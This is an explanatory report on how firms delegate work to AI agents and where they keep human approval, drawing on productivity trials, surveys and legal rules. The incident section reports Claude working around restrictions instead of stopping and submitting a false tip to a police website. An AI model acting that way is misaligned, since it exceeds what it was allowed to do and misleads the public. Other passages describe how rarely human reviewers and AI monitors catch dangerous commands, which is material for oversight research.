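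METR's 2025 trial is the best-known experiment with AI and programmers, but it is now mostly of historical interest. Sixteen experienced developers carried out 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, they mainly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that the developers used Cursor's agent interactively and didn't leave it to work alone. The trial therefore provides little evidence about delegating work to agents, even with the models of the time.

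In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals for the change in time both include zero, ranging from −38% to +9% for the returning developers and from −15% to +9% for the new ones.

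METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Many developers didn't want to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too. Still, developers who turn down paid work to avoid giving up AI must expect it to help them a good deal.

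Agents also made task time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and struggled to say how long a task had taken. If an agent runs for an hour and needs ten minutes of attention, the task takes an hour by the clock but costs the employer ten minutes of wages. A study will miss most of the benefit if it records only clock time, and it will leave out the time spent reading the result if it counts only the time spent typing instructions.

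Surveys don't solve the problem, because people can misjudge how much they gain from AI. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

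Even a perfect version of METR's trial would compare AI with no AI, so it couldn't show whether agents outperform tools.

### From written code to released software

A programmer who writes code faster may still wait for someone to review it, or for a manager to decide what to build. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain remains after such delays. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work while the developer watches, or agents that work on a task alone and return a pull request. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, because hidden use of the new tool was less likely then.

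The table shows the increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the software ready for people to use.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
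| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

The last column shows only the autonomous agents' own output, as a percentage of their users' output before adoption. Most of those users also had supervised agents, so the effects of the two kinds of agent are cumulative.

Supervised agents outperformed autocomplete at every stage, which supports the prediction. But their advantage was hundreds of percentage points in lines of code and only ten points in releases. Even those ten points are uncertain, because the developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 may have been different from those who adopted agents in 2025. Releases rose 29% for Claude Code, but the increase was close to zero for GitHub's supervised agent and for Codex.

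The averages also give a lot of weight to people who rarely code. Commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of people using supervised agents, but by 62% among the most active quarter. The 62% figure is probably closer to what a firm with full-time programmers would see.

Activity often jumps when someone takes up a new tool, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits. Commits showed a lasting rise of 23% after developers adopted the other, a tool for packaging software. Even if enthusiasm for a new tool explained the whole 23%, it would not explain most of the 109% rise with supervised agents.

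To explain why the gains shrink, the researchers treat software production as a series of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If one stage's output is multiplied by *A* and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The numbers come from fitting the model to the autocomplete results. If *A* is 2, the next stage grows by about 43%. If *A* is infinite, the first term vanishes and the next stage grows by only 59%. Applying the formula five times, from lines of code to releases, gives an increase of about 9% in releases for a machine that writes unlimited code for free, if people do everything else as before.

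This is similar to the limit that Amdahl's law sets on the gain from speeding up one part of a process. Releases rose 20% with supervised agents, which is above the limit, probably because the agents also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review. The model is deliberately simple, and Demirer and colleagues don't claim to have identified the true relationship. It also assumes that people don't shift their effort between tasks, but a programmer who writes less code can spend more time reviewing and testing.

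Another paper led by Demirer, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), is about which steps of a job AI takes over. According to Johnston and colleagues, it found that AI produces the largest gains when it can carry out an unbroken chain of steps. Suppose a job has seven steps, AI can do four of them, and a person needs five minutes to check and collect the work each time AI stops. The person spends 20 minutes on this if AI's steps alternate with human ones, but only five if the four steps are consecutive and an agent does them all before stopping. With a chatbot that returns every step to its user, the person would spend 20 minutes even if the steps were consecutive.

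The same reasoning gives firms a motive to rearrange jobs so that the steps AI does are next to each other, and to automate a human step that falls between them even if AI does it no better than a person. The drawback is that a mistake in the first step can spoil the other three before anyone checks the work.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether the extra software reached users. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or users may not have the time to find them. App store data also exclude the software that firms write for their own use, where an agent could save money without attracting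 new customers.

These results are dated. The people in the study adopted their agents in 2025, and the effect of Claude Code rose sharply once Anthropic released Opus 4.5 that November. Better models also change what people ask for. Demirer and colleagues cite a follow-up by Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, who found that developers sent Cursor's agent 44% more messages per week after new models came out in late 2025, and that the increase was concentrated in complex tasks. Melas-Kyriazi, in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, describes the data as covering 500 companies. Comparisons that hold tasks fixed will not measure this change in what people ask for.

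### Whole freelance projects

Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, show how quickly results go out of date. Agents attempt whole projects that freelancers completed for pay, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

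These scores are more relevant to delegation than scores on question-answering tests, which measure whether a system can give a single answer, as a tool AI does. To complete a project, an agent has to interpret the client's instructions, carry out many steps that depend on each other, and deliver something the client can use. If a project has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes only 36% of projects. Under the same assumptions, raising the success rate on each step from about 83% to 96% would raise the share of projects completed from 2.5% to 41.3%. A test of single steps would therefore understate how much more useful the agent had become to clients.

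Suppose a client who normally pays a freelancer $300 tries an agent first, spending $10 on computing and $20 on the time needed to check its work, and hires the freelancer only if the agent fails. The average cost is about $323 if the agent succeeds 2.5% of the time and about $206 if it succeeds 41.3% of the time, so trying the agent first saves money only at the higher of these two rates.

That calculation assumes the client recognises every failure. If the client misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs $1,000, the average cost rises to about $247. The index doesn't measure how long it takes the client to check the work or how often the client misjudges it. It also compares agents with the work of professionals, not with what a freelancer could do today with a good chatbot. A freelancer who used a chatbot to finish in half the time could charge $150 and undercut the agent,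 even at the agent's 2026 success rate.

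## Where firms keep people in the loop

Most firms that use agents still want a person to approve actions that could do lasting damage, such as changing software that customers rely on. They have been much quicker to stop requiring approval for small steps. The remaining checks exist because mistakes are expensive, the law requires a check, or nobody trusts the agent yet. Human checks can also be much weaker than they look. In a test by Anthropic, people approving an agent's commands caught only about one dangerous command in seven.

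### What agent builders reported in 2025

The most detailed account comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 306 people who build agents. Its main results are based on the 86 whose systems were in production or in pilots. The paper also reports interviews with the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in production and six in pilots.

In the survey, 68% of these agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. A coding agent would exceed ten steps by reading six files, editing three and running the tests twice. Only 60 people answered this question, so the 68% represents about 41 agents. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way.

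Survey respondents could choose several evaluation methods, and about 23 of the 31 who answered (74%) included human evaluation. The paper's abstract says that 74% of agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", which goes beyond what the survey asked. About half used a second AI model as a judge, usually alongside people, and 42% used fixed rules. Evaluation also includes testing before launch, so the 74% isn't the share of agents whose everyday work a person checks.

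The interviews show why builders stop their agents so early. An agent may plan the same job differently each time, and it makes more mistakes as the job gets more complex. Most fields outside programming have no quick tests to catch these mistakes. One team, whose agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, learns about some errors only when they cost money or delay a patient's approval.

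The builders worried more about whether their agents worked than about regulation. Of the 29 who ranked their challenges, eleven (38%) put technical performance first, a category that includes reliability. Five (17%) chose compliance and user trust, and one (3%) chose transparency and governance. The sample is small, and engineers may leave legal questions to colleagues who didn't fill in the survey.

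Many teams limit what an agent can damage, which reduces the need to watch it. One agent investigates faults in live systems but can only read data and write bug reports, so an engineer has to make any repair. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment where all output had to pass automated checks before leaving. Firms also tend to start with their own employees as users, since a colleague can spot a mistake before it reaches a customer.

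These pauses for human approval delay work less than one would expect from Gwern's argument about slow overseers. Two-thirds of the agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and some teams ran jobs in hourly or overnight batches. Interviewees said an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times as fast as giving the task to a colleague. A pause for approval therefore costs these firms little beyond the approver's wages.

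Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and events connected with the University of California, Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They left out agents that never reached a pilot, which may have been the least reliable ones. They describe their results as qualitative evidence of how builders work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

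The data are also old, since the study ran from April to November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Agents now complete far more of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index than they did then, so the ten-step limit has probably loosened. The builders' reasons may last longer, because better models don't make an insurance decision easier to verify.

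### Newer surveys

Agents have spread quickly, but most still need human help. In *88% of enterprises now use or test AI agents*, Steele (2026) reports on a survey of 513 managers and executives at large American organisations. The share with agents in production rose from 40% in October 2025 to 71% in September 2026. But among respondents whose organisations used agents, only 30% said the agents completed more than 60% of their tasks without human intervention. Steele gives no earlier figure for this, so the survey can't show whether autonomy grew along with use.

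Zapier, which sells software for building automated workflows, commissioned a survey on how firms use agents. At firms where more than half of the agents were part of a larger automated workflow, 77% of respondents said that agents completed most tasks alone, compared with 8% at other firms. Such a workflow might use fixed rules to send every billing dispute to a person and leave routine requests to the agent. The type of work may explain part of the difference, since firms with simple, repetitive work may find it easier both to build workflows and to let agents work alone.

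Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 technology workers and found that agent use had risen sharply but most organisations still limited agents' autonomy (Salivio, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, 2026). In a survey by Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring IT systems, 90% of respondents planned to pursue autonomous IT, while 77% required human approval (The Agile Brand Guide, *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT*, 2026).

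The technology news site VentureBeat asked whether firms let changes reach production, the live systems that customers and staff use, based on automated tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of firms with autonomous agents allowed some such changes in August or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July.

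A 19-point fall is large for one month. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) reports that the July survey had 108 respondents. August's had 140, of whom about 118 worked at firms with autonomous agents. Chance would rarely produce such a fall between random samples of these sizes, but these were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. More of the August respondents made the final decisions about buying AI, though Plumb notes that support also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

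VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) describes the June survey, which counted all firms, including those without agents. Plumb also gives August figures for all firms, which allows another comparison.

| Changes without human review | June, all firms | August, all firms | August, firms with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already allowed in low-risk cases | 34% | 27% | 32% |
| Planned within a year | 33% | 20% | 24% |
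| Either | 66% | 47% | 56% |

Most of the fall between June and August was in firms' plans. The seven-point fall in the share that already allowed unreviewed changes could easily be chance, since the survey had 157 respondents in June and 140 in August. Several more surveys would be needed to establish a trend, but the figures don't support the idea that firms are steadily removing people from this decision. Among firms with agents, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

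EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports on a larger survey, conducted between April and June, in which IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics questioned 1,667 executives responsible for AI. Of these executives, 48% said agents could start and complete tasks across workflows, but 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action based on AI. The survey also found that 73% of organisations had identified which decisions need human oversight, while 61% had clear and consistent rules about who or what may decide.

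The 75% is hard to interpret because a delay could last an hour or a year. It also combines delays with very different causes, which might include regulations at a bank or managers' doubts at a retailer that the agent works. In a separate survey of 2,000 technology executives, IBM (2026) found that only 11% felt completely prepared for the scale at which their organisations were deploying agents, so some of the delay probably comes from firms that aren't ready.

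### What would make a check unnecessary

It matters why a firm keeps a check, because each reason would disappear under different conditions.

| Why the firm keeps the check | What could end it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake would be expensive | Far fewer mistakes, or a way to undo them | An engineer approves a change to a payment system |
| The law requires it | A change in the law | A trained employee oversees an AI system that scores loan applicants |
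| The agent hasn't proved itself | A good record | A new support agent drafts replies but can't send them |

Distrust of agents was common in 2025. In a July survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or noncore processes (Fortune, 2025). Checks based only on distrust should fade as agents improve and firms gain experience, but checks on expensive mistakes can remain even after firms trust their agents, because under the break-even condition even a very reliable agent may be worth reviewing.

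Firms often have more than one reason to keep people in the loop. A hospital may distrust an agent, fear the consequences of a wrong diagnosis and have a legal duty to supervise it. A better agent removes only the distrust.

### Releasing software

Software teams usually let an agent work alone on a copy of the code until it proposes a change. At the self-driving vehicle company Nuro, research agents work overnight and have pull requests ready for review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At Adobe, an agent builds and checks web pages with prices and promotions for more than 90 countries, and engineers then review its work.

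A person most often steps in when a change is about to reach live systems. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, reports that agents now rank among developers' top tools for writing and testing code, but that code must still pass manual checks before it reaches production. Plumb's figures suggest that about a third of firms with agents make exceptions for low-risk agents or changes.

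This division makes sense because a mistake in a copy of the code does almost no harm. The programmer can throw the copy away. But a mistake in production can delete customers' data or take a shop offline, and restoring the old code doesn't always bring the data back.

Automated tests aren't yet good enough to replace the final review. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose firms test agents before release said that within the past year an agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. The survey doesn't show whether a human reviewer would have caught these failures, and some may have got past one.

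No general law requires a person to approve ordinary software releases, so whether firms keep this check depends on cost and trust. Firms can also limit the damage from an agent's mistakes. For example, a firm could release an agent's change to 1% of users first and reverse it automatically if errors rise. The firm would then have less need for a reviewer, even if the agent had not improved.

### Customer service

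Usually, no one checks a customer-service agent's answers before customers read them. The agent can explain a policy, look up an order or, if the firm allows it, issue a refund. A person takes over when the customer asks for one, when the agent gets stuck or when the firm's rules require a person for that kind of case.

In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting again so that customers could always speak to a person.

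Klarna restored a way for customers to reach a human but kept its AI assistant on routine cases. This change of policy is often described as Klarna giving up on AI, but in November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, more than before the change.

In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service roles after introducing an AI voice system, then withdrew the cuts in August and admitted that it had been wrong to call the roles redundant. The bank had claimed that the system reduced calls, while the staff union said calls were increasing. The reversal was about how much work the AI had removed and had little to do with whether the AI could be trusted with a given call.

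Oliver Wyman's *Why Enterprises Need Human-First AI* claims that several large firms that blamed AI for layoffs have quietly rehired into the same teams because clients demand humans. The consultancy names none of the firms, so readers can't check the claim. Other firms haven't reversed course. Salesforce's Benioff said in September 2025 that agents had helped the company cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

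The reversals are therefore better evidence that firms need people for difficult cases than that firms are abandoning agents. In a survey by the software-monitoring company Dynatrace, respondents expected a long-term 50/50 balance between humans and AI in customer support.

Handing difficult cases to staff is a weak form of oversight, because it depends on the customer to notice that something is wrong. A customer who gets a confident but false answer about a warranty may leave, and Intercom's billing rules would probably count the case as resolved. A firm can reduce the risk by limiting what the agent may do. If the agent can refund no more than $50 without approval, a single mistake costs little, and staff need to review only larger claims.

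The law plays a small part here. The EU AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it doesn't generally require a human to supervise a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries.

### Finance and medicine

Regulated industries use agents too. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 44% of the deployed systems were used in finance and banking, though respondents could choose more than one field. Much of the work in a bank, such as summarising documents or reconciling invoices, doesn't involve regulated decisions about people.

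For decisions that affect someone's money or health, agents mostly prepare the case. The insurance agent that Pan and colleagues studied always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It assists nurses and other clinicians, and it completes each subtask itself but can't change the overall goal. A second model scores its confidence in each output. Experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the others.

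All the reasons for a human check apply to medical and credit decisions. A mistake can deprive someone of a treatment or a home, and it may take months to discover. The person affected also bears much of the harm, which is one argument for requiring oversight by law.

The EU AI Act imposes that duty on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, sets prices for life or health insurance or screens job applicants, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as many medical devices. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

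- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly, and ignore or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

The firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act doesn't generally require them to approve each decision. The oversight has to suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, so a lender might be able to comply by monitoring an agent's decisions and stepping in when something looks wrong.

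These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to apply the rules from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Act's oversight duty therefore can't explain much of the delay that IBM's respondents reported in spring 2026, except where firms were preparing early.

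An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has since 2018 given people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, with some exceptions. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A lender therefore can't necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends.

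The AI Act excludes some financial uses of AI, such as fraud detection, from its high-risk category. Banks have long let software decline suspicious card payments instantly, because a person couldn't review each one while the customer waits at the till. This fits Drexler's view that people hand over fast decisions and keep the important ones. The size of a possible loss therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a person has to approve an action.

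### Does the human check work?

Adding a person to an AI system doesn't reliably improve its decisions. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI and the two together did the same task. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

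How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better alone. In one experiment on recognising birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People who knew more than the AI could tell when to ignore it, while those who knew less sometimes overruled it when it was right.

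A firm's reviewer should be better than the agent at the judgement under review. A senior engineer may well be better at deciding whether a code change is safe, but a clerk who checks an agent's fraud assessments may make them worse.

The meta-analysis is limited as evidence about agents because its experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and most of them tested tool AI, with a person making a decision with an AI's advice. The experiments also measured average performance, but a firm might accept slightly worse decisions on average if its reviewer prevented one disaster a year.

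Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people in long sessions with agents develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to the many actions they must approve. At the time, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and by August 2026 they accepted 97%.

Nearly all the requests may be harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which is better evidence of how carefully they review. Plans come up less often and involve choices that users care about. Some rejections will have been about taste rather than safety, but people do seem to read what they are approving when there is less of it.

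To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It uses a second AI model to review actions before they happen and block those that look dangerous. The human reviewers caught only six commands that it missed, so adding them would have raised the total to 943. The other 110 got past both.

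The experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had no real project to protect. Approving a command in a second or two also differs from reviewing a finished change, when the reviewer has more time and can see the whole result. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of mistakes that code review catches.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because users can leave an agent running for longer when it doesn't keep stopping to ask. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the automated check is better than constant approvals. But he notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it can withstand deliberate attacks.

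In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, replacing step-by-step approval. Enterprise customers could at first choose when to switch. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the old default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

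This strongly supports the prediction that step-by-step approval falls with experience, although the seller made the change and not only the users. Many users had already found ways around the approvals. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check because fatigue was pushing its engineers to switch off permission checks altogether. A looser rule can therefore give a firm more oversight if people would evade a stricter one.

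Anthropic removed human checks from frequent, mostly harmless decisions and advised keeping them for rare and dangerous ones. This change doesn't support the bolder prediction that human checks shrink even where errors are serious. If people pay more attention when they get fewer requests, the remaining checks might even improve.

### Anthropic's agents on the live internet

Firms may also reduce an agent's autonomy after something goes wrong. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that, during tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

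In one incident in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported. The site's operators marked it as spam. Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay illustrates the weakness of auditing an agent's actions after they happen.

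Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It could have asked employees to approve every action on a website, but its own study had shown that people do this badly. Cutting off access prevents this kind of harm even when no one is paying attention. The builders in Pan and colleagues' study took a similar approach when they gave agents read-only access.

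Anthropic didn't become more cautious about agents in general. On 22 October it announced that the automated check would become the default in most Claude apps, not only Claude Code. Anthropic could also restrict its evaluations more easily than most firms could restrict agents in daily use. A test can often run on a simulated website, but an agent that books freight or answers customers is useless without access to the real systems.

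## What slows and what speeds the change

Agents spread fastest where a firm can easily check their work, give them the information they need and undo their mistakes. Software development met all three conditions before agents existed, and most other office work meets them only in part. Better models have clearly sped up delegation. The main things slowing it are the damage mistakes can do and the time firms need to reorganise. Firms have taken up agents very quickly compared with earlier technologies, but there is little sign that they are removing human supervision as quickly.

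### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and the steps succeed or fail independently, it completes ten steps without a mistake 90% of the time, but fifty steps only 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes fifty steps without a mistake 95% of the time.

Regular checks can make up for a weaker model. Suppose someone checks the work after every block of ten steps and has the agent redo a faulty block once. A block fails 9.6% of the time, so it fails twice in a row only 0.9% of the time.

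| Fifty-step job | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 99% per step, no checks | 61% |
| 99% per step, checks find half of the faulty blocks | 76% |
| 99% per step, checks find every faulty block | 96% |
| 99.9% per step, no checks | 95% |

For this job, perfect checks are about as useful as a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes. That helps explain the ten-step limits that Pan and colleagues found in 2025. Checks that miss half the mistakes are much less useful.

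The steps in a real task aren't independent, partly because agents can notice their own errors. An agent that repairs 80% of its mistakes raises a 99% success rate per step to 99.8%, and then completes fifty steps about 90% of the time. In early data from METR, people succeeded on over 20% of 12-hour tasks, compared with about 6% expected if their failure rate had been constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that people were better than agents at correcting earlier failures, but notes that averaging over people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

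Errors can also compound. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks and observed that a confused agent tends to stay confused. The strongest models had the most "meltdowns", in which an agent starts using its tools incoherently. These occurred in up to 19% of runs. The researchers attribute this to strong models attempting more ambitious plans.

### How long a task agents can finish

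METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% or 80% success rate. At the 50% level, Claude Opus 4.5 managed about five hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tests couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. At the 80% level, the news site gentic.news puts Claude Mythos at three to four hours.

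The growth in these figures is more reliable than their level. METR (2026) timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, none of the variations tried changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

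Many businesses need a success rate well above 80%. If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, its horizon at success rate *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(0.8) times its horizon at 80%. A model that manages 3.5-hour tasks 80% of the time would manage two-hour tasks 88% of the time, but only nine-minute tasks 99% of the time. In the earlier break-even example, 88% would be more than enough when a missed failure costs $500 but too low when it costs $20,000.

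The constant failure rate may overstate agents' success on short tasks. Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that an agent's failure rate probably falls during a task. The curves behind that conclusion would cut the nine minutes to between one and seven. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's success curves can't establish such a fall, because the long tasks that agents complete may be the easier ones. In Zhao's experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of business decisions, reports a failure rate that rises as the job goes on.

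An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks fail. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks close to its 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group. But a firm that learns which of its jobs the agent always gets right can delegate those without waiting for a better model.

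Agents do worse on real work than METR's figures imply. With a 12-hour horizon and a constant failure rate, a model would complete 84% of three-hour tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's research teams completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas a researcher's request may depend on months of unwritten context. OpenAI's measure is also stricter, because a job that needed one small correction doesn't count toward the 46%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. OpenAI's researchers evidently still find such jobs worth delegating, so limited reliability has kept people involved but hasn't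 stopped them from using agents.

### Why software came first

OpenAI says agents took hold in software because a codebase contains clear context and tests make the results easier to verify. Programmers also keep earlier versions of their code, so they can reverse a bad change, at least before it reaches customers. AI companies had their own motive to improve coding agents, since better ones speed up their research.

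Easy checks also helped developers train models, because reinforcement learning needs a signal of success and a test supplies one automatically. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evidence, and the results fit this account. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued exponential progress in some areas but weaker performance on tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Even there, models improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" with newer releases such as Claude Opus 5.5.

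Agents caught on first in software, where a test will often reveal a failure within minutes. Unusual steadiness on long coding jobs doesn't explain this early start. Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for each part of a task, and the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Results also vary a lot within technical work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

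Other kinds of work meet the same conditions less fully:

| Work | Cheap to check? | Context in files? | Possible to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Partly, since unhappy customers may just leave | Mostly, for routine cases | Often, but not a false promise |
| Legal work | Rarely, since a lawyer has to read it | Documents, but not always the client's aims | Drafts, but not signed contracts |
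| Purchasing | Prices and deliveries, but not the choice of supplier | Orders and stock, but not what buyers know about suppliers | Usually until the goods ship or the money leaves |

Customer service is a good second market for agents because most individual mistakes cost companies little, which makes up for the weak checks. Companies can still be liable for those mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

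Legal work divides more sharply between routine checks and judgment. Software can confirm that a cited case exists, and an agent can compare a hundred leases with a standard form so that a lawyer reads only the differences. Whether to accept a clause depends on what the client wants and how badly the other side needs the deal, which may not be written down. The growth in legal use of Codex doesn't yet show which of these jobs lawyers delegate.

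In purchasing, an agent could reorder printer paper up to a spending limit and match each invoice to an order and a delivery. If it chose a bad new supplier of brake parts, however, the firm might not find out for a year. Firms are therefore likely to delegate routine orders long before they delegate contracts.

These are predictions more than findings. Someone who already knows that software came first can easily pick out three features of software and call them causes. A better test would be whether agents take over the checkable work in a legal or purchasing department before the rest.

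### Reorganising the work

Firms that use the same models get very different amounts of work out of them. Johnston and colleagues argue that if a model's ability alone determined adoption, use would look similar wherever that model was available. They attribute the differences partly to access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for review. Some of the variation must also come from the work itself, since OpenAI employs unusually many people whose jobs suit agents.

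Access is the most concrete obstacle. An agent that chases late payments needs access to the accounts and the customer's emails, and permission to send messages. In many firms, three departments control these, and each has to decide what the agent may see and who is responsible for its mistakes. In a typical week, 95% of active users at OpenAI use plugins to connect agents to company systems, compared with about a fifth of active users at its heaviest-using customers.

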